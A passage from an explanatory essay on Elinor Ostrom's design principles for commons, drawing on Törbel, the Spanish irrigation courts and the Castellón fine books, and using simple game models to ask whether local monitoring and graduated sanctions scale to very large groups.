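# Ostrom's design principles for commons and whether they scale to very large groups

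## What problem did Ostrom study, and whom was she answering?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist at Indiana University who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals. Many scholars of her time held that users would ruin such a resource unless a government took control of it or someone divided it into private property. Ostrom collected cases in which neither had happened and the users had made their own rules, enforced them and kept the resource productive, in some places for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features shared by the lasting cases, which she called design principles. She shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009 and was the first woman to receive it.

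### Goods and property

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of, and what one person takes from it is no longer there for others. Many boats can reach a fishing ground, for example, and a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest. Ostrom distinguished the resource system (the fish stock, the groundwater basin, the canal) from the units people take from it (tons of fish, cubic metres of water). A renewable resource lasts as long as people take units no faster, on average, than the system replaces them. She called the people who take units "appropriators"; a plainer word is "users", meaning people entitled to take from the resource.

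It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use does not diminish it. In Ostrom's example, a farmer who consults a weather forecast leaves just as much of it for the neighbours. Nobody can overuse the forecast, so the difficulty is getting people to pay for it. Free-riding means enjoying what a group provides without contributing to it or keeping its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates this with air pollution. A person benefits when others refrain from fouling the air, whether or not he does the same, which is why legislators force people to pollute less.

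Open access and common property describe who holds rights over a resource, whatever its physical nature. A car park behind a block of flats is open access if any driver may use it, and common property if the residents own it jointly and keep other drivers out. The spaces are a common-pool resource in both cases, because each parked car leaves one fewer for everyone else.

The users of a common-pool resource have to limit what each of them takes and keep the system in repair. A clean canal serves every farmer along it, including those who didn't help clean it. Ostrom therefore treated upkeep as a public good for the group, along with making and enforcing rules. Of her two main opponents, Garrett Hardin wrote about people who take too much, and Mancur Olson about people who contribute too little.

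### Hardin's herders

Hardin, an American ecologist, published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science* in 1968. He asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole gain from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, which comes later and falls on all the herders. Every herder reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin meant the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, and other writers soon applied it to acid rain, firewood shortages and the spending habits of the US Congress.

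Ostrom described the story as a game between two herders whose meadow can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing when each could have earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

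In 1978, Hardin named two ways to avoid the tragedy of the commons, "socialism" and "a private enterprise system", meaning state control or private ownership. Others insisted on one or the other. William Ophuls argued in 1973 that only a government with major coercive powers could prevent the tragedy, and Robert J. Smith argued in 1981 that creating private property rights was the only way to avoid it. Ostrom pointed out that they could not both be right, and she thought both claims were too sweeping.

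She tested state control on the same two herders by adding an agency that imposes a fine of 2 units for overgrazing. If the agency never makes a mistake, a herder with a restrained neighbour earns 10 by showing restraint and 9 by overgrazing, so both hold back. If the agency judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, missing some offenders and fining some of the innocent, restraint earns 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders then overgraze and average −1.4 each, which is worse than having no agency. With a fine of this size, the agency has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do any good, and the calculation leaves out what the agency costs to run.

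Private ownership also has problems. If two herders split a meadow and rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, each will have too little grass in one of those years. They could trade fodder or insure each other, but sharing the whole meadow would avoid the cost of doing so. Fish and groundwater move, so it is unclear what dividing them into private plots would mean.

Ostrom's alternative was a contract that the herders negotiate themselves, agreeing to split the grazing equally and share the cost of an enforcer. Either herder can refuse and be no worse off than before, and signing is worthwhile as long as each one's share of the enforcement cost stays below 10. The herders also know the meadow and can see each other's animals, whereas a distant agency has to pay inspectors for that information. Ostrom did not claim that the contract would always work, since herders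 can misjudge the meadow and an enforcer can fail them. Because the payoffs are invented, the example shows that self-governance is possible in principle, but real cases are needed to show that people manage it.

She also had evidence that the opposite assumption could do damage. When the government of Nepal nationalised the country's forests, it disrupted villages' control over them. Villagers who felt they had lost their forests began to overexploit them on a large scale. In the vocabulary above, nationalisation had turned common property into something close to open access. In 1978 the government reversed its policy and started to transfer forest land back to the villages. Ostrom cited similar results from Thailand, Niger and India.

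### Olson and the size of the group

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Olson attacked the belief, then widespread in political science, that people with a common interest will act together to further it. A later summary of his argument, *Collective Action* (2008), uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A rational, self-interested farmer will therefore not pay them.

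The argument becomes one about size when the members are alike and share the benefit equally. A member who acts alone bears the whole cost and receives one share of the benefit, so acting alone pays only if

total benefit ÷ number of members > cost of acting.

If a rule is worth $1,000,000 in total to the people it covers, and one member can secure it by contributing $100, whether that member gains depends on the size of the group. In a group of 50, each member's share is $20,000, so anyone would gain by paying. In a group of 5 million, each share is 20 cents, so the member who pays loses $99.80. The break-even point is 10,000 members. A group larger than that is what Olson called latent, because no member gains enough to justify acting alone, even though the rule is worth just as much in total.

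The example keeps the total benefit fixed while the group grows. That fits a limited catch of fish, which more people must divide, but it fits clean air less well, because each additional person who breathes it adds to the total benefit without having to reduce anyone else's share. Olson also expected large groups to fail because, among millions, one person's refusal to contribute has no perceptible effect on anyone else, so nobody has a motive to bargain with him.

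Olson allowed for exceptions. Large groups can organise if they have selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A trade union uses one when it makes membership a condition of employment, and a state does the same with taxes. A member with a far larger stake than the rest may also find it worthwhile to provide some of the benefit alone, while the others ride free. Ostrom noted that Olson left open what groups of intermediate size would do. He defined "intermediate" by how noticeable each member's actions are to the others rather than by the number of people, so a fairly large group could qualify if its members can see what their neighbours are doing.

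Some later theorists reject the link between group size and failure. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray modelled groups that lobby against one another for a prize. They found that larger groups do better, even if the prize is purely private, if doubling a person's effort at least quadruples the burden on that person. A hundred people who each do a little then bear a much smaller total burden than one person who does a hundred times as much. The result answers Olson only where many small efforts add up. It is less reassuring for a group that needs somebody to take on a large fixed burden at the start, such as drafting rules and persuading people to accept them.

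### How Ostrom chose her cases

Ostrom began studying commons in the early 1960s with the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where seawater was seeping in and the water producers were setting up institutions to stop it. In 1985 she joined a US National Academy of Sciences panel on common property and found that field researchers had already described many shared resources, but worked in separate disciplines and rarely cited one another. Her colleagues at Indiana compiled a bibliography of nearly 1,000 cases, which later grew to almost 5,000. They picked a much smaller number of these cases for close study. Each was based on extended fieldwork and covered the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

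Ostrom deliberately limited the kinds of cases she studied in the book. She compared herself to a biologist who studies a process in the simplest organism that shows it clearly, without assuming that the organism is typical. The resources she chose were renewable and scarce, and each lay within one country. Each had between 50 and 15,000 users, who depended heavily on it for their income. The users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders, which excluded most pollution. She stated that the cases were not a random sample.

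Four groups of long-lasting institutions supplied the design principles:

| Place | Shared resource | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel, Switzerland | Alpine pasture and forest | A village of about 600 people | Formal association since 1483 |
| Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, Japan | Mountain forest and meadow | Three villages | Centuries |
| Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante, Spain | Irrigation water | Up to 13,300 farms, in Murcia | Written rules in Valencia from 1435, older customs behind them |
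| Ilocos Norte, Philippines | Irrigation water | 431 shareholders in a federation of nine associations | Irrigation societies on record since 1630 |

The youngest of these sets of institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Ostrom compared them with the California basins, where users had built new institutions within living memory, and with several fragile or failed cases, including Turkish and Sri Lankan fisheries.

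Ostrom counted an institution as successful if it let people achieve productive results despite a constant temptation to free-ride. In the long-lasting cases, the resource had to have survived, and the users had to have changed their rules over time through their own procedures. She did not require proof that the outcome was the best possible. The Philippine federation, for example, could have raised its harvests by moving water from some member associations to others. It counted as a success because its members accepted the allocation as fair and each continued to give about 39 days of unpaid work a year, much of it spent rebuilding a brush dam that the river destroyed every rainy season. Because Ostrom picked these institutions for their endurance, they can show how lasting self-governance works but not how often attempts at it succeed.

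The rules in Ostrom's cases differed too much for her to recommend one best set. In Törbel, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. In Valencia, each farmer took as much water as he needed when his turn came, as long as he wasted none. Farmers in Murcia could draw water for a fixed length of time, and those in Alicante bought and sold hours of water, some of them at a Sunday auction. The auction made sense because Alicante had a dam, and bidders could find out how much water was behind it. On a river without a dam, farmers would not have known how much water they were bidding for.

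Ostrom concluded that the differences between the sets of rules helped explain why they had lasted, because each set fitted its own place. The cases' similarities had to be more general, such as who may change the rules and who watches over them. She defined a design principle as an essential element or condition that helps to account for an institution's success. She called her list speculative and was not yet willing to claim that any item was necessary.

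Ostrom thought the models of Hardin and Olson gave good predictions for large resources whose users never communicate, act independently and would find the rules hard to change. She cited the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as proof. The people in her own cases lived side by side, dealt with one another year after year and could learn whom to trust. A population of 5 million is more than 300 times the size of the largest group she studied, and most of its members will never meet. Her book leaves open whether people in a group that size would still keep to their rules under the eight principles, and whether small groups in which the principles work can combine to govern millions.

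## What do the eight design principles say?

Ostrom found the first seven principles in all of her long-lasting cases and the eighth in the larger, more complex ones. Some of them combine two conditions, and a group can meet one without the other. A village may know exactly who its members are, for example, while nobody is sure where its forest ends. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, therefore split principles 1, 2 and 4 into parts A and B before they checked the list against later case studies. In plain words, the eleven conditions are:

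| Label | Subject | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | User boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource. |
| 1B | Resource boundaries | It is clear where the resource begins and ends. |
| 2A | Local fit | Rules on when, where, how and how much people take suit local conditions. |
| 2B | Proportion | What users receive is in proportion to the work, materials or money they contribute. |
| 3 | Collective choice | Most people affected by the everyday rules can take part in changing them. |
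| 4A | Monitoring | Monitors check the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users. |
| 4B | Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to users. |
| 5 | Graduated sanctions | Users, or officials who answer to them, impose penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. |
| 6 | Dispute settlement | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. |
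| 7 | Right to organise | Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. |
| 8 | Nesting | Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation, small within large, share the work of governing it. |

### Törbel and its winter rule

Törbel, a village on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais, is the first case in Ostrom's book and shows what most of these conditions look like in practice. Ostrom relied on the anthropologist Robert Netting, who studied the village in the 1970s. His *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) found that private and common property had existed there side by side for at least 500 years. Families owned their grain fields, gardens, vineyards and most of the hay meadows. The village as a whole owned the forests, the rocky waste land, the paths and the high summer pasture, known as the alp.

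The alp lies above 2,000 metres, where the grass is too thin to mow for hay and the best grazing shifts from place to place. Private plots would have needed fences, and each owner would have had to look after his own animals. On the undivided alp, a handful of men could herd and milk the whole village's cows and make the cheese, which left everyone else free to bring in the hay.

In Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter, and it was still in force when Netting wrote. Winter feed came from a family's own hay meadows, so the yield of those meadows limited the size of its summer herd. A villager could not buy extra cattle in spring, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in autumn. Netting credited the rule with sparing Törbel the tragedy that Hardin had predicted.

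### Who may use the resource, and on what terms

In 1483, 22 residents of Törbel signed an agreement that denied outsiders rights to the common land, even if they bought land in the village (1A). Existing members kept the power to admit newcomers. An inventory of 1507 listed the common lands, and another agreement in 1519 fixed their boundaries (1B).

Boundaries like these protect people who show restraint. A villager who spends a day clearing avalanche debris, or leaves grass ungrazed, wants the benefit to go to people who do the same. If anyone may bring cattle, strangers can take that benefit instead, and the villagers face the same problem as the herders on Hardin's open pasture.

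Closing the boundary is not enough, because a small, closed group can still overgraze a pasture. A boundary also achieves little if the people living beside it don't know it exists. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2009), Ostrom gave the example of the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, whose boundaries appear on official maps and in tourist brochures. A researcher who surveyed farmers in one community on the reserve's edge found that almost 80 percent knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Ostrom welcomed a proposal to add to principle 1 a requirement that users be able to defend the resource against outsiders.

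Principle 2 concerns what members may take and what they owe. Rules that suit one place can fail in another (2A), as the Spanish irrigators' different ways of sharing water showed. Cox and colleagues cite a forest at Dhulikhel in Nepal, where the municipality banned all harvesting by villagers, who had customarily gathered leaf litter for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Few people obeyed the ban, monitoring was ineffective, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

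The other half of the principle ties benefits to contributions (2B). In Törbel, the more cows a man sent to the alp, the more maintenance work he usually owed. Shares did not have to be equal, so a family with large hay meadows, which could keep more cows through the winter, got more of the common grass in summer. A few other Swiss villages let every citizen send the same number of cows. If some users gain a lot and contribute little, the rest come to see the rules as unfair and stop following them.

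People's sense of a fair share can also change when water is scarce. In the irrigation communities of the Taos Valley in New Mexico, the amount of land a member owns normally determines both how much water they get and how much work they owe. In a drought, the communities change the shares so that everyone has enough to survive.

### Making rules and keeping them

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday use, such as how many cows a family may send to the alp. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules settle who has a say and how the group makes its collective-choice rules.

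Under principle 3, most of the people affected by the operational rules can help change them. Törbel's citizens voted on the village statutes, and those who owned cattle met every year to discuss policy and elect the alp's officials. However, not all residents were citizens, and the 60 men who signed a major village code in 1531 represented only their own families and nine others.

Users are likely to notice when a rule no longer fits, but they also need a workable way to change it. When labour became more expensive in Switzerland, villages that required unanimous consent adjusted their common-property rules more slowly than villages that did not. Where a local elite makes the rules, it tends to keep the benefits and leave the costs to others, which also breaks principle 2B.

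Jyalachitti, another forest in Nepal, was badly degraded in the 1960s, when the state owned it. A formal group of users took it over in 1992 and wrote rules based on local customs, and much of the forest grew back. At Dhulikhel, which remained a government forest, users had no way to express their views about the rules, and conditions worsened. The comparison supports the principles as a set better than principle 3 alone, because the two forests also differed in their penalties and in how people settled disputes. Belonging to a decision-making assembly may not be enough. Residents of the Tanzanian village of Endabeg belonged to one, but it was too ineffective to manage the communal grazing land.

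Someone then has to check whether people keep the rules (4A). A guard has little reason to do this well if he gains nothing from a healthy pasture and the users cannot dismiss him, so monitors must be users or answer to them (4B). In Törbel, a local official enforced the winter rule and kept half of the fines. Cattle owners also walked up to the alp on Sundays to look at their cows, and if the grass was getting worse, they could tell from the milk.

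Under principle 5, penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences, from a trivial fine to banishment. A heavy fine for a first mistake can cause resentment, but an unpunished breach can lead others to stop cooperating. The winter rule is a poor example of this principle because Ostrom and Netting both describe the fines for sending too many cows as heavy.

People can disagree about what even a simple rule requires. Suppose every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals before the rains. Ostrom asked whether a child under ten counts as a person, whether four hours count as a day, and whether a farmer may just clean the stretch beside his own field. If some households get away with sending children, others will stop sending their strongest workers, until nobody fit for the job turns up. People who forget the day or fall ill also need an acceptable way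 to make up the work.

Principle 6 requires a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes. In some places, an informal decision by a local leader is enough. Spanish irrigators, whose conflicts over scarce water could be fierce, have had courts for centuries. Törbel's code of 1531 included provisions on disputes. At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s. The two sides had no effective way to resolve the conflict, which turned violent in 1999, and four people were shot.

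### Dealing with the outside world

A fishing village can decide who fishes where without becoming a unit of government, but its rules are fragile if officials refuse to respect them. When a government insists that only it can make rules, anyone who dislikes the local ones can ask it to overturn them. Some groups have lasted a long time without official recognition, but they have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity, because an outvoted member could call in the authorities. Unanimity is slow and difficult to reach, so these groups find it hard to try better rules.

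Principle 7 requires only that outside authorities not challenge the users' right to organise. Ostrom's later wording adds that users should have long-term rights to the resource. Törbel was fortunate in this respect because the mountains kept conquerors at a distance, the region had few valuable exports, and its people made effective defensive alliances. Netting found no record of any lord or church body disputing the village's rights to the alp.

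Principle 8 applies where a resource is too large for one group, or where several groups affect one another. Each layer handles problems at its own scale. For example, one body may divide water among the main canals while another divides it among the farmers along a single canal. Swiss alp associations operate within the village, the canton and the federation, all of which accept them as legitimate. In some of the few places where people have overused Swiss alpine meadows, several villages shared an alp but had no common rules above the village level.

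### How the principles support one another

Törbel's winter rule meets several of the conditions. It applies only to citizens (1A). It ties the size of the herd to the hay that local meadows can produce (2A). Owners who send more cows use more grass and also do more of the maintenance (2B). The rule is also easy to monitor (4A). The villagers have to count the cows as soon as they reach the alp, because the number each family sends determines how much cheese it receives at the end of the season. The count also exposes anyone who has sent too many cows, and an owner who hid a cow from it would get no cheese for that cow.

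Boundaries make this kind of monitoring possible. On a pasture open to everyone, a guard who meets an unfamiliar herder has no rule to enforce. Once the village has decided who may use the pasture and how many animals each person may bring, a herder with even one extra cow is clearly breaking the rules.

People are more likely to pay a fine without resentment if they voted on the rule and helped choose the official who enforces it. Users who must enforce their own rules also have reason to choose ones that are easy to check. In Törbel and other Swiss villages, the forester marks the trees that are ready for felling, households share the work, and a lottery decides who gets which timber. Nobody may cut wood outside the cutting season, so anyone seen felling a tree then is plainly breaking the rules.

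The other principles protect these arrangements. A fair hearing (principle 6) gives a person a chance to show that he made an honest mistake. Government recognition (principle 7) makes a local vote worth holding, because the losers cannot simply have the result cancelled. In Ostrom's account, users in such a system will promise to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as the others affected do the same. Monitoring and penalties reassure them that the others are doing so.

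### Why the list is not a recipe

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared. She spent weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics, and recalled "thinking that I was a dope" when she could not find any. She then gave up on specific rules, looked for more general similarities, and checked whether the failed cases had them too. She did not think the farmers and fishers had the principles consciously in mind, and compared them to an artist who can paint an outstanding picture without being able to state the principles behind it.

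The principles are meant to explain why some institutions last. Ostrom used other variables to explain whether people organise in the first place. Her critics had proposed several of these, including small size, similarity among members, active leadership and dependence on the resource. Törbel had some of these advantages, and its history could not be reproduced elsewhere by copying its statutes. According to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*, Netting found that the village had had no resident aristocracy and no recognisable group of landless workers for at least seven centuries.

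Imposing the principles from outside can violate them. Standard rules that a ministry applies to every village will often fail to suit local conditions, which breaks principle 2A, as Cox and colleagues pointed out. If the villagers cannot change those rules, the ministry has broken principle 3 too. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary by the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University, could encourage this mistake by describing the principles as underlying "best practices".

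Ostrom preferred to turn the principles into questions for the people involved. They might ask who monitors the system and whether the monitors have good reason to do it properly, or whether someone who makes a small mistake can get a warning before anything harsher. She doubted that any list could be both necessary and sufficient for success, given how much common-pool resources differ. She claimed only that a group that meets most of the principles has a better chance of surviving many disturbances, and that one that meets none will probably fail fairly soon.

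### Must boundaries be fixed?

Principle 1 has attracted more criticism than any other, much of it from scholars who study herders in dry regions. Robinson (2019), in *Open property and complex mosaics*, explains why fixed boundaries suit these herders badly. Annual rainfall there often has a standard deviation of more than 30 percent of its average. Where it varies that much, the amount of grass probably depends more on rain than on how many animals are grazing. A group confined to one territory could lose its herd in a year when the rain fell elsewhere. Herders therefore keep both territory and membership loose and negotiate access as they need it. Many attempts to give them clear boundaries have contributed to conflict or helped break the range into pieces too small to be useful.

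Ostrom replied that a boundary can be clear without being rigid. Herding peoples often recognise several boundaries: one around where they live for most of the year, another around their pastures in normal seasons, and a third around a reserve they may enter when their own land is in severe drought. Each group has first claim on its home territory, and its neighbours have secondary rights there that depend on the season. Some of the critics partly agree, since they want to make boundaries more fluid rather than abolish them.

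Water points in Namibia work in a similar way. *Institutional multiplexity* describes associations that include every adult who lives in a place and wants to use its public water point. Members have a right to the water, and outsiders can apply for temporary use. People can cross this kind of boundary, but everyone knows who has to ask permission and who has to help with upkeep.

Ostrom's reply does not cover a more radical case from the Far North Region of Cameroon. In *Open property regimes*, Moritz (2016) drew on a long-term study of mobile herders there and concluded that open access had not led to a tragedy of the commons. Herders of any age, status or social group may enter a pasture without asking permission. If they can move freely and know where the grass is, they have a reason to avoid crowded pastures, so they spread out roughly in proportion to the available grazing. They learn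 where the grass is from scouts and, more recently, by mobile phone.

Free movement explains how the animals spread out, but something else has to limit their total number. Supporters of the idea point to the erratic climate, which seldom allows herds to stay larger than the land can feed. Behnke, whose 2018 work Robinson discusses, argued that some herding societies may often overuse their pastures, and that they accept this because a large group can better defend a large territory.

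Robinson thinks many herding systems fit neither Ostrom's model nor Moritz's. Rights are firm over some resources and loose over others, and one body may control who uses a place while another manages it. He expects this where an essential resource is always scarce and herds converge on a few highly valued areas. People have little reason to guard thinly spread grass, so a group may let anyone graze the open range and still keep strict control of the places it cannot do without.

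## How do local monitoring and graduated sanctions keep people to the rules?

A rule about water or grass achieves little unless somebody watches for rule-breakers and is willing to penalise them. Watching takes time and confronting a neighbour is unpleasant, so members can free-ride on enforcement just as they can on cleaning the canal. Social scientists call this a second-order free-rider problem. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out in 1989 that rewarding people for punishing others only creates the same problem again, because somebody has to provide the reward.

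Without monitoring, users cannot rely on one another's promises to keep the rules, so they have no reason to propose any. In every long-lasting case she studied, Ostrom found that users spent time and money monitoring and penalising one another. She concluded that monitoring must take less time and money than theorists had assumed, or benefit the person doing it more, or both.

### The farmer next in line

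Around the Spanish city of Valencia, eight canals carry water from the River Turia to about 16,000 hectares of small farms, most of them under one hectare. When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers along a channel irrigate in a fixed order, from its head to its tail. Each keeps his gate open for as long as his crops need, so nobody knows exactly when his own turn will come. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round, so farmers work in the fields close to the canal as their turns approach.

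When farmers take turns using irrigation water, a farmer waiting for his turn can see whether the one ahead of him gives in to the temptation to run the water for too long. The farmer ahead can also see whether the next one opens his gate too early. Neither has to make a special trip, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Ostrom found the same effect at Alanya, a Turkish fishery where boats take turns at the best sites. The crew whose turn it is will notice if another boat has taken its place.

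The Valencian farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals. On seven of the canals, they elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who supervises the guards and must himself farm land that the canal serves. A syndic who shares out the water unfairly can lose his job.

The seven syndics meet as a water court every Thursday outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. A presiding officer questions the parties in front of onlookers, with no lawyers, and the court rules at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. In Murcia, which has about 30 canal associations, officials draw the names of new judges from two bowls each month. *Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2024) describes the Valencian court as the oldest still operating in Europe.

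### Two years of fines

Books of fines from 1443 and 1486 survive for the irrigation system at Castellón, which was similar to Valencia's. No equally detailed records of offences are available for Valencia itself. The historian Thomas Glick studied the Castellón books, and Ostrom used his figures. Officials recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42 percent were for trying to get water illegally, and the rest were for harm such as wasting water or flooding a road.

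Ostrom estimated how often people in Castellón stole water when they had the chance. The community had about 1,000 households. If each household had a turn roughly every two weeks, it would have had about 25 opportunities a year to steal, or 25,000 for the whole community. The books record about 200 such offences a year, or 0.8 percent of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would have been only 3.2 percent.

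Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, so the community did not rely only on the next farmer in line. However, the books don't show how much each kind of watching contributed, because they don't record thefts that a neighbour's presence prevented.

The rules allowed heavy fines, but the fines actually imposed were a few pennies at most. The accuser kept a third of each fine and the syndic took the rest. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year did not appear in the book again that year. One quarrelsome irrigator made five accusations of theft in 1486 and faced 13 himself. More than half of these disputes were between the same two families. Glick found such feuds extremely rare.

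### A game of theft and watching

A simple model called an inspection game helps explain how theft could be rare when fines were so low. One person decides whether to steal water and, at the same time, another decides whether to look. A watcher who looks always catches a thief. The thief gains G if unseen and pays a fine of F if caught. The watcher loses C by looking and gains R from a catch.

If the watcher always looked, the thief would never steal, and looking would be a waste of effort. If the watcher never looked, the thief would always steal. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing his behaviour alone, only when both are unpredictable. Suppose the watcher looks with probability p. A theft then earns (1 − p)G − pF on average, and honesty earns nothing. The two are equal when

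p = G ÷ (G + F).

If the thief steals with probability q, looking earns the watcher qR − C on average. That equals zero, which is what he gets by not looking, when

q = C ÷ R.

The table shows the results for G = 10 and C = 1.

| Watcher | Fine (F) | Value of a catch (R) | How often he looks | How often the thief steals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer waiting for water | 30 | 20 | 25% | 5% |
| Same farmer, fine doubled | 60 | 20 | 14% | 5% |
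| Same farmer, very small fine | 2 | 20 | 83% | 5% |
| Hired guard with little at stake | 30 | 4 | 25% | 25% |

A higher fine reduces watching but not theft. It deters stealing at first, but the watcher then has less reason to look, and he relaxes until stealing is worth the risk again. Theft falls when the watcher gains more from catching a thief or when watching becomes easier. A farmer waiting for water has both advantages over a guard, because he wants the water and is already standing beside the canal.

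The result assumes that the fine does not affect the watcher's reward and that the watcher looks less when theft becomes rarer. The first assumption did not hold at Castellón, where the accuser kept a third of the fine. If a catch is worth 10 to the watcher plus a third of the fine, doubling the fine from 30 to 60 raises R from 20 to 30 and cuts theft from 5 to 3.3 percent. The second assumption fails if the farmers will dismiss a guard who does not look one time in five. A theft then earns 2 on average with a fine of 30 but loses 4 with a fine of 60. Higher fines can therefore deter theft if the community can make its guards look as often as required.

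Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards and Vigilantes*, compared guards with users who punish overuse themselves. In their model, behaviour with higher payoffs gradually spreads through the group, and users fund the guards through a tax. Guards could keep a community free of overuse under a wider range of conditions than users could. However, guards could also stabilise an outcome in which everyone overuses the resource and pays a penalty too small to deter them.

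### When there are many irrigators

In 1991, Franz Weissing and Ostrom published an analysis of a fuller irrigation game, in which irrigators decide whether to steal and whether to watch for others stealing. The game has no single equilibrium. As in the simple game, the amounts of theft and watching depend on the gain from stealing, the punishment, the cost of watching and the reward for catching a thief, but they also depend on the number of irrigators. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom lists that number as a factor but does not say whether a larger group has more theft or less.

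Extending the simple game to several farmers gives a partial answer. Suppose they can all watch the same thief, and each gains the full 20 if any of them catches him. Each will look less often, hoping somebody else will do it. Theft rises, but only from 5 percent to a little under 7 percent, however many farmers there are.

Dividing the gain is much more damaging. If catching a thief saves water worth 20 and 40 farmers share it equally, each gains 0.5. Looking for thieves costs 1, so nobody looks, however common theft becomes. This applies Olson's arithmetic to enforcement. Valencia's rotation counters this problem by making the delay matter most to the farmer whose turn is next, but in a larger population there may be no such person for most offences.

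### Why the first penalty is small

The inspection game gives no reason to prefer a small fine. In the table, theft is 5 percent with a fine of either 2 or 30, but the smaller fine requires over three times as much watching. That may be practical where watching takes little effort, and it resembles Castellón, where monitoring was intense and fines were low. The reasons for choosing light penalties come from things the game leaves out, such as mistakes, emergencies and resentment.

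A farmer whose crop is dying may lose far more than usual by waiting for his turn to take water. If he usually keeps the rules but takes water early this time, he may resent a harsh fine, and the neighbour who catches him knows that he could be in the same position himself next year. Ostrom thought a modest penalty would usually be enough to remind such a person of the rule. Being caught also shows him that others who break it will probably be caught too, so he has less reason to fear that he is the only one who normally obeys.

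In one of the Japanese villages in Ostrom's book, a guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles in the common forest before the official opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and believed that the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village still penalised them, but it took their reason into account and asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual payment of sake.

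If the penalty never rose, a repeat offender could treat it as a fee for taking extra water, and others might copy him. The evidence from Castellón only partly supports this reasoning. Fines there varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay, but Glick does not mention previous offences in the explanation Ostrom quotes. The books therefore show that light, flexible fines can accompany a low rate of recorded theft, but they are weaker evidence that penalties rose with repetition.

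### Obeying as long as others do

Ostrom used the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for the behavior of users who keep the rules as long as others do. She borrowed it from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had applied it to taxpayers. In Levi's account, taxpayers choose to pay if they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Coercing those who refuse helps to maintain that belief.

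The irrigators had to enforce the rules themselves, but watching each other also told them whether their own restraint was worthwhile. A farmer who looks along the canal and sees no theft learns that his neighbours are keeping their promise. Earlier theorists had treated such a check as wasted effort. In the inspection game, if this reassurance is worth 0.5 to the watcher, the net burden of looking falls from 1 to 0.5 and theft falls from 5 to 2.5 percent.

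Ostrom found no fixed rate of compliance below which a commons collapses. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka broke the forest rules, sneaking in at night to cut trees larger than the rules allowed, and almost everyone knew that the others were doing it too. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the trouble would pass. The villagers took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, also in Japan, a single breach could do far more harm. Anyone who broke a dike during a severe drought could take water that his neighbours' crops depended on, and even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended.

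People's willingness to reciprocate changes the problem that Hardin described. According to a chapter in the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), if members of a group care about reciprocity or fairness, the commons becomes what game theorists call a coordination game. Such a game has good and bad equilibria, and people can reach the good one if they can talk to one another. In Ostrom's example of two herders, a herder who overgrazed while his neighbour held back earned 11 instead of 10. If the neighbour's anger costs him 2, he earns only 9 and does better to hold back too. But if both overgraze, a herder who stops alone still goes from 0 to −1. Each herder therefore does best by doing what he expects the other to do.

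### Graduated and flat penalties compared

Many game-theoretic models of long-term cooperation have relied on a much harsher threat, known as "grim trigger": everyone cooperates until somebody breaks the rules, and then everyone stops cooperating for good. This can work in a model where nobody makes mistakes, but at Castellón it would have failed almost at once. If farmers made an honest mistake only once in 10,000 turns, then with 25,000 turns a year the community would have had about an 8 percent chance of getting through a year without one.

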